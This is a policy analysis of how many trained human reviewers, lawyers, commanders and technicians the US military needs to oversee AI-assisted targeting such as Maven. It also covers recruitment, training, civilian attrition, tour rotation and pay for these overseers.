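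Lawyers would run short early. Giving five minutes of legal advice on each of 5,000 items takes about 116 lawyers, and of the almost 55,000 people the Air Force deployed in 2003, 80 had legal jobs of any kind. A commander's time is even harder to increase. At five minutes a decision, one commander can decide on 120 strikes in a ten-hour day. To handle more, the commander has to delegate to more junior officers or approve targets in batches.

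A few thousand reviewers would still be a small part of the American armed forces. Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later. The Pentagon could find 2,080 people among them, although someone who can use Maven doesn't necessarily know when to overrule it. A small country that wanted to process targets at a similar rate would have much more trouble finding that many people.

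Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go faster and hope units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. Whitworth repeated this hope in 2025. A 20-person cell doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. Spending ten minutes on each would require 167 people reviewing at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of such software, warn that its speed may lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that judgment takes, because AI does not speed up every step equally.

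No staff could look at everything the sensors collect. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. Some drone footage already went unwatched before Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyze it with AI. A force can hire enough people to check what the software flags, but they can only check samples of the rest.

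### Posts that someone must always fill

Some posts must be staffed day and night, even when there is no work to do. A year has 8,760 hours, so on the same assumptions, each of these posts takes 6.7 people to fill.

Colonel David Baxter, who commanded an air defence brigade, told Laird and Timperlake (2018), in *Visiting the US Army’s “Silent Service”*, that a Patriot missile crew has three people and a battery needs at least three crews, because "you can only sit in the van for so long looking at the scope". Those nine people can cover the whole day only if each works eight hours every day with no days off. That is a bare minimum for a deployment. A permanent watch requires closer to 20 people, the number the formula gives for the same three seats. Baxter said it takes four to six months to build a well-trained crew, so a battery that enters a crisis one crew short will probably stay short.

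The same calculation applies to a headquarters. Suppose a targeting cell always has an analyst, a lawyer, an officer with authority to approve strikes, and someone who knows how the software fails on duty. Those four seats take about 27 people. The United States has eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations around the world, and all of them had Maven licences by early 2026. One such cell in each would take about 290 people, including 73 software experts, even if there were few targets to review. Commands could share the experts by secure video link, which would save many of these posts as long as the link worked.

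### How many machines one person can watch

For someone on the loop, engineers estimate the largest number of vehicles that one person can supervise as

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs attention. Waiting time is how long it goes without that attention because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed. The 1 in the formula stands for the vehicle the operator is dealing with while the others run by themselves.

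If a surveillance drone flies alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 such drones, provided none has to wait. But each of the six needs help a sixth of the time, and if they need it at random times, two or more will need it at once about a quarter of the time. If the average wait is two minutes, the limit drops to 10 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5, or three whole drones.

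If the drones are armed and each interaction is a ten-minute decision about whether to attack, then with the same two-minute wait the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 1, or about 1.8, so one person can supervise one drone. The number of drones a person can fly is thus a poor guide to how many can attack under that person's judgment.

In 2026, drones in the war in Ukraine mostly took several people each to operate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the team behind one strike by a first-person-view drone at three to six people. They include a pilot who steers the small craft through its onboard camera, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Steckler reported in August 2026 that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one pilot, even drones that coordinate in swarms. In January, the chief executive of The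 Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance systems, had called the state of swarming "overstated".

AI has saved labour there in a different way, by making each flight more likely to succeed. Steckler cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a crew needs one or two flights to get a drone to its target, down from between five and ten. The crew stays the same size, but its commander has several times as many attacks to judge per hour of the crew's work.

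Experiments have reached higher ratios of machines to people in easier conditions. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated one person supervising several drones. Accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones a person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed them. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a field exercise in which one person commanded a mixed swarm of drones and ground robots. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Commanding swarms this way could reduce the number of crews air forces need, which they have struggled to find. But the commander assigned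 tasks to groups of robots and did not have to decide whether each of a hundred attacks was lawful.

### The first day of a war

A yearly average understates the workload on overseers' busiest days. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalled that American forces had struck 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day and about 6,000 within ten days. With the later total of 13,000 over 38 days, that implies roughly 560 a day for the rest of the first ten days and 250 a day over the next four weeks. The first day's total was about three times the 38-day average.

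A force staffed for that average could almost keep up with the 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Reviewing them for half an hour each would take 500 hours, and its 48 reviewers could supply 480 if all were called in and each worked ten productive hours. But a service at peace has little reason to keep a wartime staff. If it had planned for 50 targets a day, it would have seven reviewers, who could give each of the 1,000 targets about four minutes if they worked the same hours.

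In 2003 the United States tried to close this gap before the fighting began. According to the U.S. Air Force, the air operations centre had 672 people before the campaign and nearly three times as many two days into it. Only about 43 percent of its staff had received formal training in how such a centre works. On 2 March, 17 days before the air campaign began, the Air Force stopped people in 99 specialties from leaving the service. About one in six of the personnel it deployed came from the reserves or the National Guard.

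The United States chose when to start that war and spent months building up for it. A country under surprise attack would begin with a number closer to the 672. Most of its reservists would still be in their civilian jobs, and those who arrived first might have trained on an older version of the software.

Planners can reduce the first day's workload by reviewing targets in advance. This works well for bridges and bunkers if someone keeps checking the list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. A site moved to the no-strike list could therefore remain a target in an old copy. A shared system like Maven should reduce that risk. Advance review helps little with mobile launchers, which have to be found and judged on the day. A country under missile attack would want to hit those targets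 most urgently.

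## Who is being recruited and trained now

The Pentagon may already employ enough people to fill these posts, but nobody can check because it apparently still hasn't counted its AI workforce. After almost two years of work, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which posts required AI skills, and so could not forecast how many people it would need.

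To count a workforce, the Pentagon normally defines who belongs to it, then assigns codes to people and posts in its personnel databases. Civilians mostly carry a code for their occupation, such as 1560 for data science, and each military service has its own codes for uniformed jobs. A soldier who has spent three years learning how Maven fails would probably appear in the records as an intelligence analyst, as would one who has never used it. By late 2023 the Pentagon had written several AI "work roles", each a set of tasks and the skills they require, and had listed some occupations that do AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for coding the roles, setting up a qualification programme or updating the guidance, and had no timeline for doing so, and GAO made three recommendations.

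| GAO's recommendation | The Pentagon's plan | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for finishing the definition and the count | Issue new guidance and name a manager for data and AI staff in each service, by March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline | Code the AI work roles by September 2026, with extra funding needed to finish | Open |
| Match the personnel plan to the department's strategy and use consistent terms | Publish a revised personnel plan (done) | Partly addressed |

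The Pentagon sent GAO these plans in August 2024 and had sent nothing more by September 2025. There seems to be no later public update, although the Pentagon's own target date for coding the roles has passed.

The third recommendation has probably become harder to carry out. GAO objected that the department's plans used overlapping terms, including "digital talent" and "innovation workforce". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official reports and job titles (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Anyone searching personnel records will now have to look for both the old terms and the new one.

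Even a finished count would leave out many overseers. The Pentagon's AI work roles include a test specialist and a risk and ethics specialist, but the analyst and the lawyer who reviewed the truck would keep the job codes of their own professions. In 1990 Congress passed a law that defined the defence acquisition workforce and ordered the Pentagon to identify the posts in it. Congress could do the same for people who review what AI produces.

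### The Army's AI officers

The Army created 49B, its career field for AI officers, on 31 October 2025. Officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected were to change specialty by 1 October and finish the transition over the following year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join*. It was unclear then how many officers the Army wanted, and more than a year after creating the field, the Army does not appear to have published how many it chose.

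Internal Army documents described in Military.com's *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025) included plans for an enlisted AI specialty and a parallel track for warrant officers, but only the officer field has opened so far. Many of the people who first look at the software's target nominations are enlisted soldiers or warrant officers, whose ranks still have no AI specialty.

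According to the U.S. Army, 49B officers learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, and their main job is to bring those systems into use across military operations. The published job description does not include checking what the systems produce. If these officers also act as reviewers, they will be judging software they have been told to get into service. A force that wanted independent review would have to give some of them a separate post, preferably under a different boss.

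The Army is training other builders. It has turned sergeants into warrant officers from its Army Software Factory, which finds soldiers with a talent for programming. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*, they received 12 months of training, and the Army picked them through a special panel because the usual route from sergeant to warrant officer was too slow.

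### Ten robotics technicians

The new role closest to an overseer is probably the robotics technician, or 390A. The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October 2026 after a 19-week course. All are warrant officers and will begin in special operations units.

Candidates for the US Army's new robotics technician job learned to write code, use AI, fly and drive various robots, link them in networks and defend against enemy robots. They must build, from scratch, drones that navigate without GPS or radio, according to Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. At the end of the training, they had to design, print and program a new system in field conditions, according to Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*.

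After training, their main duty is to advise commanders. In *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026), Michael Updike, the warrant officer who designed the programme, said that headquarters from brigade level up did not understand how to fit robots into their operations. One graduate said that a technician has to understand the tactical situation to give good advice. The job therefore requires knowledge of both the military task and how a particular system behaves. For example, someone who has built a drone that steers by its own camera should know what makes it get lost, and can tell a commander when not to send it.

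The Army presents the technicians' job mainly as helping units use more robots. It wants them to fix problems on the spot and find inventive uses for drones, and its public descriptions of the course don't mention practice in checking a machine's choice of target. Whether a technician acts as an overseer will depend largely on whether the commander asks what could go wrong as well as how soon the drones will be ready.

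When designing the programme, special operations leaders considered making robotics an extra duty for soldiers who already had a full job, but rejected the idea. Fletcher reported that Jerry Brown, a senior warrant officer in the Special Forces, said it could not be "an additional hat" for someone on a team. Other programmes could usefully copy this decision. Tracking a targeting system's faults, for example, probably cannot be an extra duty for an intelligence analyst either.

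Very few people are being trained. Under the earlier assumptions about posts that must always be filled, ten people can staff one seat around the clock with three to spare, and one of the ten is already teaching the next course. If the school trained ten people at a time and ran two courses a year, it would need more than three and a half years to produce the 73 software experts needed to fill one permanent seat in each American combatant command, even if nobody left.

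Classes are small partly because the Army is selective. It screens candidates with interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of coding and robotics, and the graduate who spoke to Lawrence had nearly twenty years' experience with drones. The Army could train people faster by accepting weaker candidates, but commanders would then have less reason to trust their advice.

On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to create posts for the technicians in all applicable units. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, is sending some of the first to experimental formations outside special operations, according to an Army release carried by Soldier Systems (2026), a military equipment news site. Slayton reported that in the same week the Army moved more than 600 soldiers from other fields into a new space specialty. The Army can evidently reassign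 people in large numbers, so the shortage for now is of people who can pass the robotics course.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he would create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt. On 30 November, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

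The project had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and as of 5 December there was no public report on whether it had done so. It has until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January to nominate a commander. The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027.

That direction could increase the supply of overseers more than any single Army course, because it would reach every service, but it could also do very little. West and Strasiser described the command's mission as integrating the force with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win on cost. Services will probably respond by creating jobs for people who fly, repair and buy drones. To produce overseers, they would also need posts for people who test the drones' behaviour and supervise their attacks, and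 the mission statement gives them no particular reason to create any.

The command will also compete for the people it is supposed to help produce. As a new four-star headquarters, it needs its own technical staff, and so does the Army's new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, described in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Both will want people from the same pool of ten experienced robotics technicians.

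The Navy started earlier, introducing an enlisted robotics specialty in 2024 with an initial pool of sailors that it called "small and selective" (Correll 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). The US Naval Academy is also setting up a school for computing, AI and robotics, which should be complete by summer 2027. According to the academy's release, its leaders hope graduates will be able to lead units that mix people and machines and to "operate ethically". A student who arrives when the school opens will graduate in 2031 as a junior officer with little experience of any particular weapon.

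### Experts from outside

Hiring qualified adults is much quicker. The Army gives direct commissions to doctors and lawyers, and has extended them to fields that include AI, data science and robotics. In *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent* (Lincoln, 2026), an Army officer reported that a board in May and June 2026 considered 60 candidates. The Army used to commission about 50 people a year this way, and the process could take years. It now holds a board every quarter and aims to commission people less than six months after they apply.

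The 60 candidates were for all the high-demand fields, including logistics and engineering, and Lincoln did not say how many were accepted or how many were in AI. Future groups may include AI engineers "supporting targeting and decision-making". An engineer in a targeting cell could explain to the analyst why the software keeps mistaking pipes for launch tubes, and would have an officer's rank when telling a commander that a target nomination looks wrong.

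The Army's best-known outside recruits are advisers. In June 2025 it made several technology executives, from companies including Meta and Maven's builder, Palantir, lieutenant colonels in the reserve. It added three more in June 2026, as Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*. One is the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Their unit, Detachment 201, consists of part-time strategic advisers to senior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*. They might persuade a general to pay for better testing, but they will not review target nominations themselves.

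### Training for everyone else

Most people who use military AI will never join one of these specialties. They learn a tool through whatever training comes with it. By May 2026, most Maven users had probably used the system for less than a year. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a hub that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, and offered them free training on it. According to DefenseScoop, military personnel gave GenAI.mil mixed reviews and had many questions about how to use it in their daily work.

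A staff officer who knows that a chatbot can invent a source is less likely to pass a false report up the chain of command, and catching such mistakes takes no special expertise. But the training is mostly general knowledge of AI or instruction in how to operate the software. Neither teaches a Maven user how often the software mislabels trucks in a particular region, or whether a recent update made it worse.

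Every new user can also add to the output that someone has to review. Counting accounts would be less useful than counting the users who have seen the test results for the tool they rely on, and those who can spot planted errors in an exercise. A service could collect both figures fairly easily, and the second would show whether the training works.

### The civilians who left

The Pentagon was losing civilian employees much faster than the services were creating these jobs. It had 778,188 civilian employees in December 2024 and 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE's downsizing impacts at DOD*. That is a loss of 82,940 people, or 10.7 percent, under the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government.

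Many civilian employees accepted an offer to resign later and take paid leave until then, usually for five to nine months. They stayed in the official count while on leave, so offices lost their work well before the statistics showed it. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reported about 53,200 approved deferred resignations. It also found that a hiring freeze led the department to hire about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. The freeze may have hurt AI staffing more than the resignations did, because a department short of a new skill depends heavily on new hires. Officials exempted some posts from the freeze, including doctors and contract auditors, but it is unclear whether many AI specialists were exempt.

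A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department had managed the departures carefully and had continued to fill critical roles. But officials in the parts of the department that GAO examined reported strained capacity and difficulty analysing the effects of the cuts, along with some benefits, such as better organisation. The Pentagon had no plan to assess the lessons of the cuts but agreed to make one.

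None of these totals shows how many people who oversee AI have left. The government's "technical" category made up 43.6 percent of civilian departures in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. It covers jobs below college graduate level, including dental assistants, nursing assistants and data entry staff, so the figure doesn't measure how many engineers left. A serious loss at a small but important office can also be too small to notice in the totals. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which looks after its testing facilities, had 23 civilian employees in September 2025. If five of them left, the center would lose more than a fifth of its civilian staff, with no visible change in the department's total.

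The best evidence about AI staff comes from the Pentagon's central AI office, which runs Maven and is supposed to carry out GAO's first two recommendations. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* cites current and former officials who said that many of the office's senior leaders and technical employees left in 2025. Budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* show that the office also abolished its chief technology officer's post and the directorate under it. One person quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) estimated that the office's data platform, Advana, had its contract staff cut by 80 percent and turnover of close to 60 percent. Advana mostly supports logistics, finance and readiness, so this one estimate should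 not be generalised to the whole office.

The Pentagon reorganised the CDAO again in August 2025, when the deputy defense secretary moved it under the department's research chief. The office said the change would speed up the adoption of AI (CDAO, 2025). Its head left that December (DefenseScoop, 2025). In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. By then its website listed only two leaders, and an anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's programme director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were unfilled. The Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven.

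Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, is more positive. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the new structure was a chance "to move much more quickly". The office may well deliver software faster, but testers would then have more versions to examine and users more faults to learn. The loss of experienced people will make it harder for the office to keep up with both.

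Less is known about testers and lawyers. The Pentagon has cut its main weapons-testing office, but there is no public figure for the loss of people who can test AI. Civilian lawyers are counted only within the overall total. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Hegseth had approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. That maximum is about five times the number needed to give five minutes' advice on each of 5,000 nominations a day. It is unclear how many of the lawyers who went had ever advised on targeting.

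### Other countries

Other armed forces publish much less about their AI staff. In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in January 2025 that the Ministry of Defence needed to improve its AI skills considerably, along with its data and digital infrastructure. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about human control, citing secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors.

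Contractors can supply some of the expertise overseers need, since a company's engineers often know the faults of its software better than anyone in the military. But they cannot make a commander's decisions, and they may hesitate to tell a customer that the product is failing. A military that depends on contractors needs enough experts of its own to recognize when they are wrong, and a small force like Britain's has fewer people to spare for this than the US military does.

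China releases nothing like the GAO audit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has more or fewer qualified overseers than the United States. Its conscripts serve for two years, which leaves little time to learn to judge a complicated system well. Most of its expert overseers would therefore have to come from officers, long-serving sergeants and civilian staff. An American official who argues that China will field AI without waiting for overseers is guessing about Chinese policy, with no public count of Chinese staff to test the guess against.

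Israel's technology companies employ many people who already know the armed forces, because most Jewish citizens do military service and many remain in the reserves. The American programmes are trying to create the same advantage. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that reservists who worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta had joined soldiers from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, to develop AI tools during the war in Gaza. Israel could call up in days the kind of engineer that the US Army hopes to commission in six months. However, those reservists were building tools rather than overseeing their use, as most of the new American specialists will be.

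## Rotation, promotion and retention

The earlier estimate of 694 reviewers, enough to spend half an hour on each of 5,000 items a day, assumed all of them already knew the job. Many would be new to it. The US military moves about a third of its members every year, according to a RAND figure in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2016).

### Why people keep moving

According to *Air Force Assignment Durations* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for the service, the Air Force rotates people to keep its units staffed and to give future leaders a range of experience. Rotation also makes assignments fairer, because without it some people would spend a whole career at a remote base while others stayed near their families. Pentagon policy lists only two grounds for a move, national security and equitable treatment.

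Overseas posts determine much of the timing of rotations. Tours abroad, school places and squadron commands have fixed lengths, and when one ends, someone has to leave another post to fill the vacancy. An analyst in Nebraska who has just learned how a targeting system fails may have to move to Korea because an analyst there has finished a tour.

Fixed-length tours explain only some of the movement. In the RAND team's model, based on 2024 moves, 2,587 officers a year left ordinary posts to replace someone in a fixed-length one, while 3,390 moved from one ordinary post to another. The researchers believe enough of the moves between ordinary posts are optional to give the service some flexibility, but they haven't tested this. Pentagon policy does not require anyone to move within the continental United States just because a set time has passed. It sets a minimum stay there of three years, but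 officers of every grade averaged less than that from 2002 to 2025.

Custom also keeps personnel moving. *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that airmen expect to need frequent moves for promotion. The senior officers who set the standards rose by moving. In Federal News Network's *Having expertise doesn't always mean the system knows what to do*, a guest discussing the Air Force's regional experts said that airmen whose expertise goes unused can reasonably fear that specialising will hurt their careers. Officers also have to fill jobs outside their field. According to RAND, some of these jobs improve their chances of promotion, but others prevent them from gaining depth in a specialty, and managers of the space and cyber fields thought the problem deserved a formal study. U.S. Cyber Command has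 acknowledged that many skilled operators quit when they had to choose between an unrelated military job and a lucrative private offer.

### What short tours cost

An Air Force official told Atkinson and colleagues that people take about a year to become effective in a new assignment. That is one person's estimate, and a complicated job could take longer, but it is a reasonable starting point for reviewers of AI output. The number of new people needed each year is then

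entrants per year = proficient reviewers needed ÷ (tour length − time to proficiency)

and the total staff is the number of entrants multiplied by the length of the tour. With three-year tours, keeping 694 proficient reviewers in post takes 694 ÷ (3 − 1) = 347 entrants a year and 1,041 people in all, a third of whom are still learning. With six-year tours it takes about 139 entrants and 833 people.

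The difference in entrants matters more than the difference in total staff, because every entrant needs a training place and some of a proficient colleague's time. Training 347 reviewers a year in classes of ten, the size of the Army's first robotics technician course, would take 35 classes.

In practice, Air Force officers on tours with a set minimum or maximum length left 0.43 years early on average, or about five months. Some people quit the service altogether. Software updates can also make part of a reviewer's knowledge out of date. The table shows the separate effect of each. The last two rows assume, for illustration, that a tenth of the remaining reviewers quit at the end of each year, and that after the first year each annual update requires three months of relearning.

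| Assumption | Entrants a year, three-year tour | Total staff, three-year tour | Entrants a year, six-year tour | Total staff, six-year tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone serves the full tour | 347 | 1,041 | 139 | 833 |
| Everyone leaves 0.43 years early | 442 | 1,136 | 152 | 846 |
| A tenth quit each year | 406 | 1,100 | 188 | 882 |
| Annual update takes three months to relearn | 463 | 1,388 | 185 | 1,110 |

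When people leave a three-year tour five months early, the number of entrants needed rises by more than a quarter, because all the lost months come from the period when they would have been proficient. People may also contribute little in the months before a move. One RAND expert told the researchers, "A month before a move, someone pretty much becomes useless to you."

The figures for updates are averages and probably understate the problem. Everyone receives an update at about the same time, so for three months a year nobody would be fully proficient, and adding reviewers would not help. Relearning rarely takes a full year, since an analyst still knows what a rocket launcher looks like, but if it did and updates came yearly, no tour would be long enough. A force that updates its targeting software often would still gain less from longer tours than from testing each version before use and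 telling reviewers which faults have changed.

Short tours have one advantage for a force that expects a sudden war. Over six years, three-year tours would produce about 2,080 former reviewers, compared with 833 from six-year tours. Some could return to help in the first days of fighting, when the number of targets is highest. How useful they would be depends on how much the software had changed since they left.

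### Whether longer tours help

The evidence that stability improves a unit's work is weaker than one might expect. In 2003 the US Army began replacing individual rotation with a system that kept people together in a unit for longer, on the theory that this would make units more cohesive and therefore more effective. RAND's *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008), a doctoral dissertation, found no strong or widespread relationship between the stability of battalions' leadership and their proficiency scores at the National Training Center, where the Army stages large mock battles.

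That result shows that stability does not always help, but it concerns the leaders of combat battalions, who had probably learned the basics of their work in earlier posts. Someone who reviews the output of a particular AI system has more to learn on arrival. There seems to be no published test of how reviewers improve with time in post. A service could run one fairly cheaply by planting errors in exercises and comparing the scores of reviewers with three months, a year and three years in post.

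More is known about retention. Atkinson and colleagues analysed the records of almost 160,000 officers and 840,000 enlisted airmen from 2006 to 2023. For officers, each extra year in a tour was associated with a 7.5 to 9.3 percentage point lower probability of leaving the service after that tour. For enlisted airmen, the probability was 10.0 to 10.4 points lower. They cite a 2001 GAO report that also linked longer gaps between moves to higher satisfaction and retention.

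These associations are large, but nobody assigned tours at random. People who like their base and their boss may stay longer in post and also stay in the service. If so, forcing a longer tour on someone who dislikes them would not have the same effect. The association was also weaker for enlisted intelligence staff, who are among the people most likely to review target nominations.

Over whole careers, however, the same study found that each additional move was associated with a lower likelihood of leaving, by about 10 percentage points for officers and 6.7 to 9.0 for enlisted airmen. Much of this is probably survival bias, since anyone who stays for twenty years accumulates more moves than someone who leaves after four. But the researchers think some people also value the change and better prospects that come with moving, and the exit survey they analysed supports this.

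In a survey of departing personnel, 49 percent of majors and lieutenant colonels said that too many moves had influenced them to leave, and 8 percent said too few. Among the most junior enlisted airmen, 12 percent cited too many moves, 44 percent too few, and 62 percent a stagnant job. Only 27 percent of leavers completed the survey, and it did not cover people who stayed. Still, the gap between the groups is wide enough to suggest that a six-year tour could suit a lawyer in a targeting cell but lead a young analyst to leave.

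The RAND team recommends lengthening average tours from 2.5–3 years to 3.5–4 years. For reviewers, a four-year tour needs 231 entrants a year and 925 people in total, which achieves more than half of the saving from moving to six years.

Militaries could also change people's jobs without moving them. The Space Force is considering this, and a general told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Space Force Considering Fewer Moves Between Bases for Guardians*) that members could do several assignments in one area without stunting their professional growth. For overseers, the kind of job also matters. An analyst who goes from reviewing nominations to testing the same software, and then to teaching new reviewers, would keep using what they know, unlike one who takes over the base's housing office. Local moves already make up 12.7 percent of Air Force officers' moves, but only 5.6 percent of enlisted airmen's.

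Other forces are also trying to move people less often. Atkinson and colleagues report that the British Army plans to lengthen many officer tours from two years to four, with exceptions that include posts too high-pressure to hold for that long. A wartime targeting cell might well be one of them. If a post takes a year to learn, the longer tour would cut the number of entrants needed by two-thirds. The US Marine Corps has told the officers who assign Marines that they should make more use of local changes of post and that staying in one place should no longer count against anyone. It reported fewer unnecessary moves in 2023 but did not say how many fewer.

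### Pay

The gap between military and civilian pay depends on the kind of overseer a service wants to keep. Leading AI companies commonly pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year, much of it in shares. A US Army captain with about five years' service receives roughly $120,000 in pay and allowances, plus health care and the prospect of a pension. A tester who can find faults in a neural network could take one of those company jobs. An analyst who can recognise a launcher in overhead images mostly has defence contractors and intelligence agencies to choose from, so a modest bonus should do more to keep the analyst than the tester.

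The Pentagon's pay tables show how large it thinks the gap can be for civilians with scarce skills. DCIPS (2026), the personnel system for the Pentagon's intelligence civilians, pays staff in three certified cyber roles 65 to 80 percent above the base federal scale. At the bottom of grade 13, the salary is $154,573, including a supplement of about $63,600. Other federal employees usually get a smaller local supplement, so the advantage over colleagues is less than the full $63,600. Soldiers get much less extra pay. The Army's special pay for cyber assignments ranged from $200 to $1,500 a month, or at most $18,000 a year, according to Army Cyber Command's *FACT SHEET* (2024).

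Paying that maximum to all 833 people in the six-year example would cost about $15 million a year, which is very little for the Pentagon. There seems to be no public estimate of how many military AI specialists such a payment would keep. The payment might also be hard to make dependable, as the Pentagon's new Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay shows.

Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay is sensibly designed. It pays people for reaching basic, senior or master skill levels and adds a monthly sum for especially demanding duties, including instruction, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces ‘Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay’* (2026). The Pentagon requested $103 million for cyber incentive pay in fiscal year 2027, but the services often divert money for bonuses to basic pay, food and housing.

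On the day the scheme began, 1 October 2026, *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that cyber troops in at least one service were likely to face significant pay cuts. Some of the cuts were reportedly up to $1,000 a month. The head of Army Cyber Command denied that anyone would lose pay (Ceder, 2026, *‘Nobody’s losing pay’*). By the middle of the month, the Pentagon had let the services keep their old payments for a year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). The troops may not lose anything in the end, but a specialist weighing a civilian offer now has reason to discount the military’s promises about pay in 2028.

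Bonuses can also use up most of the savings from longer tours. Atkinson and colleagues cite an earlier RAND estimate that the Pentagon could save $95 million a year by requiring longer tours, but only $19 million if it paid people enough to accept them.

In 2026 the Army began to tie reenlistment bonuses to performance. It ranks soldiers against others in the same unit and career field, and an infantry soldier who reenlists for four years can get $2,775 at the lowest level and $3,700 at the highest, Task & Purpose reported. In a targeting cell, a ranking like this could penalise the reviewer who rejects the most nominations, unless those doing the ranking check whether the rejections were right.

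### Careers for people who stay technical

The American military usually addresses the promotion problem with warrant officers, who can rise without leaving their field. By March 2024, the Air Force had not appointed active-duty warrant officers for more than 40 years. Its senior enlisted leader said that month that it would probably choose candidates for its first new cohort that summer, with the aim of building expertise in digital fields (Cohen 2024, *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer*). Even the first of these new warrant officers have had little time in the role, so it is too soon to judge whether the change keeps people in the service.

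A technical career doesn't remove the need for competitive pay. The Army has long had warrant officers who fly helicopters, and it still offers them bonuses of up to almost $210,000 to stay (Sampson, 2026, *Army offers bonuses topping $200K to keep aviation warrant officers in uniform*). Warrant officers also change posts, so one who spends twenty years in AI will keep the general and military knowledge but may have to learn a new system's faults every three years. The service also loses some of its best sergeants, because it usually makes warrant officers out of them, and warrant officers seldom command. A warrant officer can tell a commander that a target nomination looks wrong, but usually can't stop the strike.

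A separate promotion track for commissioned officers, such as the Army's AI field, would put specialists closer to command. Officers who transfer into a new field through the Army's voluntary programme must serve three years after training, according to the U.S. Army's *HRC Expands Retention Initiatives for Officers*. If an AI officer takes a year to become proficient in the first post, the Army can count on about two years of proficient work. After that it has to persuade the officer to stay, and a small field has few senior posts to offer. Officers who spend their careers in such a field will also know less about the rest of the Army than the generalists they compete with for command.

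The Army is trying something more modest for junior officers. In 2025 its Company Grade Retention and Incentive Program guaranteed 35 first lieutenants a return to their division after the course that prepares them to be captains. They came from combat branches and owe two extra years of service in return (Sampson, 2026, *US Army expands unit stability program for junior officers*). The Army called the pilot a success and expanded it to 16 units and commands in 2026 (Sherwood, 2026, *2025 CGRIP a Success, Army Expands Program for 2026*). It made that judgment only a year after the pilot began, before anyone could know whether the officers would stay beyond the time they owed.

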